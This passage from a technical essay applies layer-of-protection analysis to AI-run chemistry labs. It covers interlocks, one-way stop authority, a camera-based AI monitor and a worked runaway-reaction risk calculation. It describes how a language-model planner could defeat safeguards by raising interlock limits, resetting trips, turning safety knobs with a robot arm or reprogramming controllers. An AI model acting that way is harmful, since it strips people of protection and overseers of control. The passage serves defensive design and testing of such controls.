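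The third condition follows from the planner's defensible PFD of 1, which means the planner contributes nothing towards the target for a severe injury. In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the American cybersecurity agency CISA, gave similar advice for power stations, waterworks and other critical infrastructure. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment. Its reasons are that models may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false data. The guidance does not cover laboratories, but these reasons apply there too.

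CISA also tells operators to check whether an established technology meets their needs before they add AI, which supports the fourth condition. Staff can test a temperature switch in a few minutes, but they must run a new set of at least 29 drills on a model after every update.

### When the conditions conflict

Sometimes only the fourth condition holds. For example, a freezer full of samples might warm up slowly over a weekend. A cheap alarm would catch this, but a model that already reads the freezer's temperature might catch it well enough, and nobody can get hurt, so the laboratory can reasonably choose between them by cost. The first three conditions should be firm rules, and the fourth should be a strong default that a laboratory may set aside when only property is at risk.

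The conflict is harder to resolve when no simple device can prevent the hazard. A planner that misreads the inventory could have a robot mix two chemicals that react violently. The first and third conditions rule out relying on the planner, but no ordinary sensor can recognise the wrong liquid in a bottle. The laboratory should reduce the hazard itself, for example by keeping the two chemicals in separate cells so that no robot can reach both, or by using amounts too small to injure anyone. If neither is practical, a person should check the labels. A model can check them as well, but its check should not count as a protection layer.

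A model may also be the only automatic way to detect an emergency. A camera system could detect that someone has collapsed, while a simple motion sensor cannot tell a collapsed person from one crouching at a cupboard. Leaving out the model because such an emergency is serious would only remove a useful warning. The laboratory should use the model but also keep a protection that works without it, such as a ban on working alone or a personal alarm that sounds unless the worker presses a button every few minutes.

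### Six devices

*Automated Shut-down Systems*, a chapter of the *Handbook for Process Safety in Laboratories and Pilot Plants*, notes that laboratories and factories share many of the same problems with shutdown systems but differ in the number of interlocks. For process equipment, IEC still lists the 2016 edition of IEC 61511-1, as amended in 2017. For the safety controls of machines, IEC (2026) published edition 2.2 of IEC 62061 in March. Robot cells have their own standard, ISO 10218-2:2025.

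This table applies the four conditions to common laboratory hazards. The details are inferences from ordinary engineering practice, and the hazard analysis for a particular experiment may require something different.

| Device | Hazard | Sensor and logic | Final action | On power loss | What the model may read but not change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-temperature cut-out | Fire or boiling | Separate thermometer and a controller with a fixed limit | Cuts heater power until someone resets it | Heater stays off, even when power returns | Temperature, limit, trip status |
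| Pressure relief | Bursting vessel | A spring or a disc that bursts, with no electronics | Releases pressure to a safe place | Still opens | Pressure, position of any shut-off valve |
| Gas detection with supply shut-off | Explosion or poisoning | Gas detector with a fixed threshold | Closes the supply valve and sounds an alarm | A spring closes the valve | Concentration, detector faults, valve position |
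| Ventilation-failure interlock | Build-up of vapour | Airflow sensor in the duct | Stops heating, dosing and gas supply | Same action, as the fan has stopped too | Airflow, trip status |
| Robot-cell gate and emergency stop | Impact or crushing | Gate switch, stop buttons and a safety relay | Stops the robot | Brakes hold the arm and the gripper keeps its load | Gate position, stop status |
| Dosing limit | Overflow or a runaway reaction | Balance or flow meter with a fixed total | Stops the pump and closes the feed valve | Feed valve closes | Amount dosed, limit, valve position |

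A heater control unit from the equipment maker Chemglass has an over-temperature cut-out. One controller holds the process at, say, 80 °C. A second controller with its own temperature sensor cuts the power at 85 °C, and the power stays off until someone resets it by hand. Staff can test the cut-out at any time by setting its limit below room temperature, which should trip it immediately.

The limit has to suit the experiment. The University of Minnesota's *Safety Alert Hot Plates* (2021) warns that factory cut-outs on hot plates act at 360 to 550 °C, while the vapour of a heated oil bath can ignite at 180 to 320 °C, so the oil could catch fire before the cut-out acts. The alert recommends hot plates with an adjustable limit on the temperature of the plate itself. This limit still works if someone knocks the thermometer out of the liquid, an accident the alert describes.

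University rules for unattended heating often require a fail-safe device, but some define it loosely. East Carolina University's *Heating Devices* gives a thermostat as an example, but the thermostat may itself stick, so the laboratory needs a second device. Some older ovens have no over-temperature protection. A manual from the manufacturer Heraeus permits its ovens of this kind to run only with harmless loads and under supervision, and a language-model planner should not count as the supervisor.

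**Pressure relief.** The University of Pennsylvania's safety office, Penn EHRS, tells researchers never to heat a mixture that gives off vapour in a closed system without accounting for the pressure. A relief valve limits that pressure, and steel vessels can also withstand some excess. According to Bridges and colleagues, manufacturers test these vessels at 130 or 150 percent of the valve's opening pressure, and a catastrophic rupture is unlikely below about 300 percent of the vessel's rated pressure. These figures apply to inspected and maintained vessels, not to improvised glassware.

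A fault in a gas detector should close the valve, just as a gas leak would. Otherwise a broken detector would look the same as clean air. The valve should be close to the cylinder, because a valve beside the experiment cannot stop a leak in the pipe between them. ANSI, the American standards body, reports that the 2019 edition of NFPA 45, the American fire standard for chemical laboratories, added language on the explosion hazard of mixing flammable and oxidising materials. A laboratory that supplies both hydrogen and oxygen to one reactor may therefore need to close both valves.

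A model can still be useful here. It could detect a concentration that rises a little every day but stays below the threshold, and prompt someone to look for a small leak.

**Ventilation.** The 2024 edition of NFPA 45 is current, according to Document Center's *NFPA-45 Standard on Fire Protection for Laboratories Using Chemicals*. *NFPA 45 2024 Fire Protection for Laboratories Using Chemicals* describes its new requirements for ductless fume hoods, which filter the air and return it to the room. These hoods need a sensor downstream of the filter as well as an airflow sensor, because air can flow normally through a filter that no longer removes the vapour.

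For robot cells, ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025) has separate clauses on power loss (5.2.10), restart interlocks and resets (5.5.7), emergency stops (5.6.2), protective stops (5.6.3) and overriding protective devices (5.8.4). A protective stop acts automatically, for instance when someone opens the cell's gate, whereas a person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button.

The standard sets a default level for each function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists SIL 1 for the emergency stop and SIL 2 for the protective stop. The stricter level makes sense for the gate's protective stop, because it protects people who may not know they are in danger. A designer may choose a different level, but only after a more thorough risk assessment. Since 7 September 2026, a machine that follows the standard is also presumed to meet the safety requirements of the European Union's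 machinery law that the standard covers.

People may open a gate many times a year, so its interlock operates in high-demand mode, where the SIL limits the rate of dangerous failures instead of the probability of failure on demand (PFD). SIL 2 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years. No planner has a comparable record. A model would also be too slow to stop the robot. Even at the standard's reduced speed of 250 mm per second, a robot moves half a metre while a model takes two seconds to answer.

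Bridges and colleagues advise against running a LOPA for a hazard that a specific standard already covers. By that reasoning, a laboratory can usually follow ISO 10218-2 for the gate and use LOPA only for the chemical hazards. But the standard assumes that the people near the robots are working adults, so a teaching laboratory may need more protection.

The simplest dosing limit is a small supply bottle. In the earlier example, ten permitted doses of 5 mL overflowed a 40 mL vessel. If the bottle holds only 35 mL, the planner cannot cause that overflow, whatever commands it sends. This needs no sensor, but it depends on people filling the bottle correctly and on no other pump feeding the same vessel. When the experiment needs a larger supply, a balance under the bottle can measure the amount dispensed and close the valve at a fixed total.

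### What an interlock's boundary includes

An analyst has to count everything that could prevent a safeguard from acting, so Bridges and colleagues include shut-off valves and both hardware and software bypasses, even if these are not on the plant's drawings.

In studies by several companies, relief valves had a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.001 to 0.02. This was often lower than the chance that a shut-off valve in the same pipe was closed, which was 0.01 to 0.04 even though the shut-off valves were tagged to stay open.

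Suppose a relief valve has a PFD of 0.005 and the chance of a closed shut-off valve is 0.02. The PFD of the whole layer is

1 − (1 − 0.005) × (1 − 0.02) = 0.025

Buying a relief valve that is five times as reliable lowers this only to 0.021. Removing the shut-off valve lowers it to 0.005.

If the pipe needs a shut-off valve, for example so that staff can service the relief valve, the site can install two relief valves with a three-way valve that always leaves one path open. Alternatively, it can use a set of keys that forces staff to open the valves in the right order, or position switches that prevent the equipment from starting while a valve is closed. With any of these measures, or an independent audit that shows an error rate below 0.005, the site can claim a PFD below the default of 0.1.

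If a model can edit an interlock's set point or reset its trips, the interlock depends on the model just as it depends on the shut-off valve. Suppose a cut-out has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01, and there is a 3 percent chance that a model has set its limit too high. If the two are independent, the layer's PFD is 1 − 0.99 × 0.97, or about 0.04, and the risk reduction factor falls from 100 to about 25.

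The true figure could be much worse, because the two are probably not independent. If a planner wrongly rates a mixture as safe at 120 °C and the cut-out trips at 85 °C, the same error gives it a reason to raise the limit. If it raises the limit in half of such cases, the PFD is 1 − 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.5, and the factor is only about 2. People make this mistake too, but a planner with permission to change the limit can make it in seconds and at night.

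Repeated resets are also dangerous. If the model resets the cut-out whenever it trips, the heater keeps returning to the limit, and the cut-out has to shut it off each time. Staff may not find out that the main controller has failed until the cut-out fails too.

Removing the model's network permission may not be enough to protect an interlock. In the LabApprentice experiment, the planner used a robot arm to turn the knob of an ordinary hot plate. Such an arm could also turn the knob that sets the safety limit or press the reset button, so these controls belong behind a cover or out of the arm's reach. A planner that operates valves might close the pipe to a relief valve. A coding agent might reprogram the controller that contains the interlock.

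The laboratory still has to let the model read the interlock's status, or the planner may keep sending commands to a heater that has no power. CISA recommends pushing data out of the equipment network without giving the AI system lasting access to that network. On a single heater, a cut-out with a spare electrical contact could do this by signaling "tripped" and accepting no commands.

Staff can then test the boundary with a harmless load in the vessel. First they disconnect the model, create the fault and check whether the interlock acts. Then they reconnect the model and use its account and tools to try to raise the limit, reset the trip and switch to maintenance mode. They create the fault again and repeat the check. An interlock that passes only the first test still depends on the model.

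### Letting a model add a stop

A model that earns no credit can still help, provided it has one-way authority. It may add a stop, but it may never remove one. For a heater, the rule is

**heater on = heating requested AND cut-out not tripped AND airflow normal AND no stop from the model**

An electrician can build this by wiring the switches in series, so that current flows only when all of them are closed. The model can turn the heater off by opening its switch, but closing it has no effect while the cut-out is open.

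Möller and colleagues apply a similar rule to maintenance on RoboChem-Flex. Their software lets the planner start and stop experiments, but only an operator can put the platform into maintenance mode and take it out again. This mode blocks new work without cancelling the current experiment, which makes people more willing to use it when they open the enclosure. If anything inside can injure someone, the enclosure still needs a door switch. Software filters can also enforce one-way authority, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that unknown reactions and complete sensor failures still require a safe shutdown.

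Whether a model should be able to remove its own stop is less obvious. A sensible compromise is to let the model delay a step that has not begun and end that delay itself, but to have a person decide on the restart once the model has stopped equipment that was running. Suppose the model stops a heater because someone is blocking the camera, and the person then walks away. The vessel has cooled in the meantime, and the model may be wrong about why the camera picture changed, so a person should decide whether to restart the heater, even though making the laboratory wait until morning seems wasteful.

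One-way authority works only if the laboratory knows which direction is safer. Lowering a maximum temperature usually reduces risk, but a substance that melts at 70 °C could solidify and block the relief pipe if the model lowers the limit to 60 °C. Engineers should therefore list the permitted stops and limit changes for each piece of equipment.

Even a model that can only add stops can increase risk. Suppose it causes 100 false stops per year, and once in every 1,000 restarts an operator makes an error that could overheat the vessel. The false stops then add 0.1 initiating events per year, as many as an ordinary control loop that fails once in ten years. CISA warns that false alarms also distract operators, who may then make further mistakes. A laboratory should count false stops and remove the model's ability to stop equipment if its stops cause more trouble than they prevent.

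### Chemist Eye

*Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a monitor of this kind in the University of Liverpool's automated chemistry laboratory, which has three mobile robots. Camera stations look for people without a lab coat, people who may have had an accident, and fires. The system can play spoken warnings, send messages to staff, and freeze or move the robots, whose lithium batteries could make a fire worse.

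Two small vision-language models interpret the images by answering questions about them. The researchers recorded scenes in the real laboratory and replayed them in simulation. In the best case, LLaVA-Phi3 correctly judged whether someone was wearing a lab coat in 97.5 percent of images. It distinguished standing people from those lying, sitting or crawling in 97 percent.

Accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the questions. The same model was 74 percent accurate when asked only whether the person was wearing a lab coat, and 97.5 percent accurate when the researchers asked three questions and searched the answers for words such as "coat" and "white". For posture, one long yes-or-no question reduced accuracy to 50 percent, and the model did not follow the required answer format 93 percent of the time. An answer took about 2 to 13 seconds, depending on the model and the questions.

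An infrared camera detects possible fires without a model, by checking whether a monitored spot exceeds a fixed temperature (55 °C in the tests). The system asks a model where the robots should go only after the camera reports a possible fire. This division follows the fourth condition, since a threshold is easy to test. Cutting the power to an overheating hot plate at the same threshold would not require a model either.

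The researchers also tested how well the models chose new positions for the robots on a map. An answer failed if it put a robot too close to the danger, made robots block each other or named a position that did not exist. This table combines the results for two types of map.

| Situation | Model | Successes with no list of positions | Successes with a list of safe positions only |
|---|---|---|---|
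| Accident | LLaVA-7B | 7 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Accident | LLaVA-Phi3 | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Fire | LLaVA-7B | 7 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Fire | LLaVA-Phi3 | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

Ordinary software made the list of safe positions by drawing a boundary around people and hazards, so most of the improvement came from a fixed rule. Even the best result, one failure in 20, gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 0.22 on the failure probability, which is too high for a PFD of 0.1. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues conclude that such models are not yet trustworthy enough to make safety decisions on their own but show promise for alerting people. Newer models would probably score higher, but they would still need time to answer and depend on the cameras and the network.

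Under one-way authority, Chemist Eye could freeze the robots but not move them. It froze them every time it detected a missing lab coat. A moving robot can hit someone or drive through a fire, but a frozen one might block an exit or stand beside the flames. The researchers suggest fixed safe areas, but note that a robot also needs a safe route to reach them. Until a laboratory has tested such a system, keeping parked robots away from exits and heaters is simpler.

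Freezing the robots also interrupts work. The published accuracy does not separate false alarms from failures to notice a missing lab coat. But if the system wrongly reported a missing coat in 2.5 percent of its checks on people wearing one, checking once a minute would freeze the robots needlessly about 12 times in an eight-hour day. Staff would soon want to switch the system off. Requiring two alarms in a row would help, although a model that misreads a coat in one image may well misread it in the next. For a missing lab coat, a spoken warning is usually enough, and the robots need to stop only when someone is near them.

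### When stopping is dangerous

Switching everything off is not always safe. In a runaway reaction, heat speeds up the reaction, which then produces more heat. According to Scientist Live, a laboratory temperature controller with an ordinary over-temperature cut-out may respond by shutting down completely, which also stops the cooling the reaction needs. Huber's Unistat controllers have a separate "Process Safety" setting for this situation.

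The amount of unreacted material determines how serious the problem is. Suppose a full batch would warm the vessel by 120 °C if no heat escaped, and the equipment stops when 30 percent of the batch is in the vessel but unreacted. That material can still warm the vessel by 0.3 × 120, or 36 °C. If the vessel was at 60 °C, it could reach 96 °C, well above the boiling point of ethanol. The right response is to stop the heater and the feed but keep the cooling and the stirrer running.

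The four conditions still apply here, but they require only that the protection work without the model and do not specify what it should do. An interlock that always stops both heat and feed and leaves the cooling on is safe whether a rise in temperature comes from the heater or from the reaction, so the laboratory does not need a model to work out the cause.

The interlock should also stop the feed if cooling fails, before much material builds up. Bridges and colleagues list possible causes, including a tripped pump, a blocked pipe and a closed valve. They recommend confirming that the cooling works before the dangerous part of a reaction begins. For very hazardous reactions, some plants first run a dummy batch to test the controls and the cooling supply. In an automated laboratory, a flow sensor in the cooling line could block the feed pump until water is flowing, regardless of the planner's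 output.

An interlock should also stop the feed when mixing fails. On a magnetic hot plate, the stirring bar can lose contact with the magnet that turns it, which can cause splashing, poor mixing and damage to the vessel, according to the University of Minnesota's *Hot Plates*. The motor may still be turning, so a sensor on the motor would not detect the failure. If the feed continues, unreacted liquid can collect in one part of the vessel. Restarting the stirrer then mixes it all at once and may release the heat of reaction in a few seconds. Neither a person nor the planner should restart the stirrer until a chemist has estimated how much liquid has collected.

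A power cut can stop the heater, feed, cooling and stirrer together. For a reaction that needs cooling, the laboratory can put the cooling pump and stirrer on a battery and test the battery under load. It is often easier to add the reagent so slowly that little of it is unreacted at any time. If only 5 percent of the batch in the example could build up unreacted, the vessel would warm by no more than 6 °C, so losing all power at 60 °C would leave it below the boiling point of ethanol.

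## What does the calculation look like for one reaction?

*Safe-SDL* shows how its safeguards would stop a dangerous command. In its example, a planner sends a pump the command to add a catalyst all at once instead of drop by drop over 30 minutes. The reaction would then produce heat faster than the cooling could remove it. This example suits a complete LOPA because the error is easy to define and several different safeguards could stop it.

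### An illustration, with real accidents behind it

In the *Safe-SDL* account, the planner chooses a single dose to finish the reaction quickly. A simulation predicts that the temperature would reach 300 °C, so the software rejects the command and requests a slower addition. The planner then proposes an addition over 30 minutes, the simulation stays within its limits, and the experiment goes ahead.

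*Safe-SDL* calls the catalyst example a "documented intervention" and links it to UniLabOS, an operating system for automated laboratories, but gives no site, date or chemicals. The paper on that system, *UniLabOS* (2025), describes four uses, and none includes a rejected catalyst addition or a runaway reaction. Its simulations check for robot collisions, impossible movements and wrong liquid volumes. The closest match is a water-electrolysis test in which the system lowered the current to protect a catalyst from impure water. Without a record of the event, the example is best read as an illustration.

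People have made the same kind of mistake in real plants. *How to Prevent Runaway Reactions* (1999), a case study by the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes a 1997 explosion at a resin plant in Columbus, Ohio. Contrary to the procedure, all the raw materials and the catalyst went into a reactor at once, and the operator turned on steam to heat them. When a high-temperature alarm sounded, the operator turned off the steam, but the reactor exploded shortly afterwards. The explosion killed the operator and injured four other workers.

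In another case, the procedure itself was dangerous. *Morton International Explosion*, a summary by the US Chemical Safety Board, reports that researchers had designed a dye process that added one ingredient in four equal portions. In 1990, managers at the plant in Paterson, New Jersey, decided to add it all at the start. A runaway reaction there injured nine people in 1998. An approver who compared a plan with the changed procedure would have found nothing wrong.

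A check on total quantities would not catch the error either, because both plans add the same amount of catalyst to the vessel. In *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, Sakharov (2026) uses the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, to make the general point that safety limits have to cover the path between two states as well as the states themselves.

### The complete LOPA

Every number in this calculation is an assumption. The planner writes 2,000 plans per year for this kind of reaction, and 0.5 percent of them order the catalyst all at once. That gives 2,000 × 0.005, or 10 initiating events per year. If every safeguard fails, the vessel bursts and kills one person. The target frequency for that outcome is 0.00001 per year, the value Kenexis's *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)* slides give for a single death.

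Four layers could keep the plan from causing an accident. The first is a software check, a fixed rule in the pump's locked driver that rejects any catalyst addition shorter than 30 minutes. Next, a person reads the exact commands and approves or rejects them. If the catalyst still goes in too fast, a SIL 1 temperature trip with its own thermometer acts to stop the reaction. Finally, a relief device releases the contents into a closed tank.

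| Layer | Assumed demands per year | Assumed PFD | Events that get past it per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software check | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Human approval | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| SIL 1 temperature trip | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Relief into containment | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The result is 0.0001 deaths per year, or one in 10,000 years, which is ten times the target.

The second column shows how often each layer has to act. The software check must block a dangerous plan almost every month, and the relief device must open once in a century. One dangerous plan per year reaches the approver, who must read about 1,991 plans to find it because the software check removes only nine.

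The trip has to act once in ten years, which is well within low demand. If the software check and the approver both stopped working, it would face ten demands per year, which is high demand. According to Lundteigen and colleagues, IEC 61511 allows a SIL 2 function to have no backup hardware in low demand, but requires it to keep working after one hardware fault in high demand. A laboratory that relies on its early checks to keep demand low may therefore buy a trip without the backup hardware it needs if those checks are weak.

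### Can the trip and the relief device stop this reaction?

The PFDs of 0.1 and 0.01 are valid only if the equipment can handle a full dose of catalyst. A trip that only stops the pump would have a PFD of 1, because the catalyst is already in the vessel. The trip has to stop the reaction itself. EPA lists ways to do this, including neutralising the catalyst, adding water or another diluent, and dumping the contents into a vessel of quench liquid. These work only if the runaway is caught early.

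This rough calculation assumes that the contents start at 60 °C and need 1,500 joules of heat to warm by 1 °C. With all the catalyst present, the reaction at first releases 6,000 watts, and the cooling removes 1,000 watts. The temperature then rises by (6,000 − 1,000) / 1,500, or 3.3 °C per second. It reaches a trip limit of 80 °C in about six seconds, or sooner if the reaction speeds up as it warms. The quench valve has to open and the liquid has to mix in within a similar time.

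The relief device may be too small. In the Columbus accident, the emergency relief system could not vent the pressure. Waldram and Singh, in *Inherently Safer Processing*, treat gradual addition as a separate case when sizing a vent, so a device sized for the 30-minute recipe may not protect against a single dose. EPA warns that in some reactions the pressure rises so quickly that no practical vent would be large enough. If the relief device were too small, its PFD in this scenario would be 1, and the frequency would be 0.01 deaths per year, a thousand times the target.

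### Four ways to change the result

The basic calculation misses the target by a factor of ten, and adding a second language model seems an easy way to close the gap. This table keeps the assumed 10 initiating events per year and changes only the PFDs. A PFD of 1 means the layer gets no credit.

| Variant | Software check | Reviewing model | Human approval | Trip | Relief | Deaths per year | Meets 0.00001? |
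|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing model credited | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | On paper |
| Reviewer shares the planner's weights | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | No |
| Approver also saw only the planner's summary | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | No |
| Approver restored, SIL 2 trip | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | Yes |

The laboratory meets its target without changing any equipment if the analyst credits the reviewing model. But the reviewer is a second session of the planner's own model and may well approve a single dose because it saves time, so the analyst removes the credit by assigning the reviewer a PFD of 1, and the laboratory misses its target again. A PFD of 1 is probably too harsh, since the reviewer will catch some errors, but even if it caught half of them, the result would be 0.00005 deaths per year, five times the target.

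The approver's credit disappears for a similar reason. A planner's summary such as "add 30 mL of catalyst solution and stir" gives the right amount but omits the time. The approver could have spotted the error in the pump command, which specifies the flow rate. Without this credit, the trip has to act once a year instead of once in ten years, and the result is a hundred times the target.

In the last variant, the approver reads the pump command and the laboratory replaces the SIL 1 trip with a SIL 2 trip. The result is the same as with the reviewing model, but the laboratory can now support the extra factor of ten with failure data and regular tests of the trip. The planner and the reviewer receive no credit, though the laboratory can keep the reviewer as an extra check.

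This variant has no margin, however. If someone leaves the trip switched off for 1 percent of the time, its PFD rises from 0.01 to about 0.02, and the result is twice the target. Bridges and colleagues want LOPA to count this human error.

According to AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute to which CCPS belongs, an analysis whose target concerns deaths may also include the probability that someone is present. If people are near the vessel a tenth of the time, the basic result falls to 0.00001, which meets the target without any change to the laboratory. But the laboratory should not rely on this factor, since an alarm may draw someone to the vessel.

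### Which assumption matters most

A tenfold error in any of these numbers changes the result tenfold, but some could be further off than others. This table changes one assumption at a time in the basic calculation, and the ranges are assumptions too.

| Assumption | Value used | Range tried | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans per year | 2,000 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 0.00005 to 0.0002 |
| Share of plans with the error | 0.5% | 0.005% to 5% | 0.000001 to 0.001 |
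| PFD of the software check | 0.1 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| PFD of the human approval | 0.1 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| PFD of the trip | 0.1 | 0.01 to 1 | 0.00001 to 0.001 |
| PFD of the relief device | 0.01 | 0.01 to 1 | 0.0001 to 0.01 |

The answer depends most on the share of plans with the error, which changes it by a factor of 1,000. The laboratory meets the target easily at the low end of the range for that share and misses it by a factor of 100 at the high end.

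Such a wide range is realistic. *A Case Study in Human Reliability* describes a review of LOPAs for unloading hazardous materials at the American food and agriculture company Cargill. The initiating frequency differed by up to three orders of magnitude between seemingly identical processes because the analysts had used different assumptions and failure rates. The final risks were still of a similar order of magnitude, so other differences between the studies must have offset these. Cargill then used a single method for estimating human error to make the frequencies consistent across its studies. No comparable method exists for planners, so a laboratory would have to measure for itself what share of plans contain the error. By the formula for clean tests, it would need 598 representative plans without the error just to support the assumed 0.5 percent.

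The size of the relief device could change the basic result the most. If the device is too small for a full dose, the frequency rises by a factor of 100, whereas the high end of the error share raises it by a factor of only ten. The laboratory should therefore check the device's size before it spends months measuring the planner's errors.

The table also assumes that the layers fail independently. Sakharov warns that even a small shared cause can dominate the result. In the SIL 2 variant, the trip and relief device fail together with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. If solid deposits could also disable both at once, with a probability of 0.001, the joint probability would be about 0.0011. The result would then rise from 0.00001 to 0.00011 deaths per year, which is 11 times the laboratory's target.

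### A pump that cannot deliver the dose too fast

The laboratory can avoid most of these uncertainties by changing the pump. CCPS's *A Checklist for Inherently Safer Chemical Reaction Process Design and Operation* (2004) recommends physically limiting how fast a reactant can enter a vessel, for example with a metering pump, a narrow feed line or a plate with a small hole. The same devices can limit the flow of a catalyst.

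If the dose is 30 mL of catalyst solution and the new pump delivers at most 1.2 mL per minute, whatever rate the planner sets, the dose takes at least 25 minutes. The laboratory still has to show that this is slow enough. *Limiting Reactive Feeds By Inherently Safe Design Methodology* describes how to do so by first finding the highest safe temperature, then working out how much heat the vessel can lose and how much the feed system can deliver, and finally checking that the greatest possible flow, even after the worst failure, keeps the temperature below the limit.

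A simple model can illustrate the check. If the temperature stays constant and the reaction rate is proportional to both the catalyst and the remaining starting material, the greatest heat output during a steady addition is

**peak heat = 0.61 × H × √(k / T)**

where *H* is the total heat of the reaction, *k* is the fraction of the starting material that would react per second at first if all the catalyst were present, and *T* is the addition time in seconds. Assume that *H* is 360 kJ, enough to warm the contents from 60 to 300 °C, and that *k* is 1/60.

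| Addition | Peak heat | Assumed cooling capacity |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 6,000 watts | 1,000 watts |
| 25 minutes, the pump's maximum speed | about 730 watts | 1,000 watts |
| 30 minutes, as intended | about 660 watts | 1,000 watts |

Even with the pump at full speed, the reaction produces less heat than the cooling can remove. The planner may still write ten wrong plans per year, but each one now makes an experiment run slightly fast instead of causing a runaway. The runaway scenario no longer has an initiating event, so there is no frequency to multiply. This holds whether the error share is 0.5 or 5 percent, and whether or not the approver read the flow rate.

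This holds only if the catalyst can enter solely through the pump. The scenario would become possible again if a robot arm could pour from the catalyst bottle or a technician fitted a faster pump. A faster pump need not be a serious problem if the other layers remain. If one is fitted 1 percent of the time, the ten wrong plans produce 0.1 initiating events per year, and the four original layers reduce this to 0.000001 deaths per year, a tenth of the target.

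Other scenarios need their own calculations. The pump limits only the volume of solution, so it cannot correct for a solution that is ten times too strong. In the model, that mistake raises *k* tenfold and increases the peak heat to about 2,300 watts, more than twice the cooling capacity.

The pump also does not protect against a cooling failure. When the pump runs at its maximum speed, the heat output peaks after five minutes, with about 61 percent of the starting material still unreacted. Stopping the pump then does not stop the reaction, because the catalyst already in the vessel keeps working. Without cooling, the remaining material could warm the contents by another 146 °C, to about 206 °C.

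Changing the recipe would also reduce this hazard. CCPS advises against having all the chemical energy in the vessel at the start, and prefers feeding in one reactant gradually, at a temperature where it reacts almost immediately. If the chemistry allows it, the laboratory could put the catalyst in first and use the slow pump for a reactant, so that little unreacted reactant builds up.

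## Where does the method stop working?

The slow pump solves the catalyst problem because an analyst already knew that a fast addition was dangerous. LOPA starts from a list of scenarios that engineers and operators have drawn up in a hazard review, so it cannot find such dangers itself. Bridges and colleagues note that a LOPA involves almost no brainstorming and advise against running one during the review because it takes time away from finding scenarios.

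### Reactions that nobody has listed

Such a list is hard to complete for a laboratory that searches for untried reactions. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) points out that these laboratories are attempting a wider range of chemistry. Bensalem and colleagues argue more generally that nobody designing a language-model agent can list all the ways it might fail.

*Safe-SDL* describes an AI-directed synthesis that produced an unexpected by-product. Because it had the same mass as the intended product, the standard measurement did not distinguish the two, and the system continued to the next steps and ended up with a useless mixture. If the by-product had been unstable, a LOPA written for the intended product would have covered the wrong substance.

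Analysts can also list the right event but misjudge its consequences. Bridges and colleagues believe that before the Buncefield accident, most analysts would have expected an overfilled petrol tank to cause a pool fire inside the wall around it. Instead, a series of explosions started a fire that engulfed 20 large tanks and burned for five days. An analyst who underestimates the harm also sets too lenient a target, and accurate PFDs cannot correct that error.

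A laboratory can deal with unlisted reactions by limiting the harm any experiment could do. Suppose each vial holds at most 2 grams, and the rules on ingredients keep the energy release below 3 kJ per gram. The worst reaction would then release 6 kJ, enough to warm a 1 kg aluminium block around the vial by about 7 °C. The vial may still burst because the heat starts inside it, so the laboratory also needs a shield that has withstood such a release in tests. A 500-gram batch of the same mixture could release 1,500 kJ.

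The analyst can then replace a long list of unknown reactions with one scenario, in which the vial releases all its energy. Nobody knows how often this would happen, so the cautious choice is to assume it happens in every experiment and check that the shield still protects people. *Safe-SDL* recommends similar constraints for materials synthesis, such as capping total energy and keeping temperatures within the materials' limits even if cooling fails completely. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists related strategies, including building a system stronger than necessary and dividing it into compartments so that damage cannot spread.

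An energy limit does not prevent every kind of harm. Two grams of material could give off enough toxic gas to hurt someone, so the ventilation has to handle the worst gas that the permitted ingredients could form. The quantity limit must apply to the total amount that could react together, since a rack of 100 vials with two grams each holds 200 grams.

Limits on the class of material are harder to enforce, because harmless ingredients can form a hazardous product. A chemical compatibility table, like the one in Delley and colleagues' digital twin, may have no entry for an untried combination. The software should then refuse the experiment or refer it to a person.

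These limits rule out some useful work. A laboratory that wants to make 500 grams has to exceed them, but by then it should have measured how small samples behave. It can then list the scenarios for the larger batch and use LOPA as usual.

### Errors that repeat

Relief valves fail partly at random, so one valve may stick at a pressure that opens another of the same design. A program's errors are systematic, so if it fails on an input, it fails every time it receives that exact input. Giving a program a PFD may therefore seem meaningless, since its response to each input is either always right or always wrong.

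Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, replies that the uncertainty lies in which inputs will arrive. Nobody knows when the program will next meet one that triggers a fault. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, define the PFD as the probability that the program responds wrongly to an input drawn at random from those it receives in use:

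**PFD = sum over all inputs of (probability of the input × probability of failure on that input)**

The second factor is 0 or 1 for a program that always gives the same answer to the same input. It may be between 0 and 1 for a language model, whose answers can vary, but the sum still works.

Suppose a model monitors a vessel for overheating. There are 1,000 equally likely patterns of readings, and the model always misses 20 of them, so its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.02. The laboratory then changes solvents, and those 20 patterns become five times as likely as each of the others. The PFD rises to 100 / 1,080, or 0.09, although the model is the same.

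Ladkin and Littlewood require future inputs to have exactly the same distribution as past ones. They give the example of software that stops performing its critical function when a particular combination of inputs switches on its maintenance mode. If that combination never appeared in the operating records but occasionally occurs at a new site, the software will fail there whenever it occurs, even though the inputs are otherwise identical. A planner that searches for new reactions changes its own inputs on purpose, so its old test results become less relevant as the search continues.

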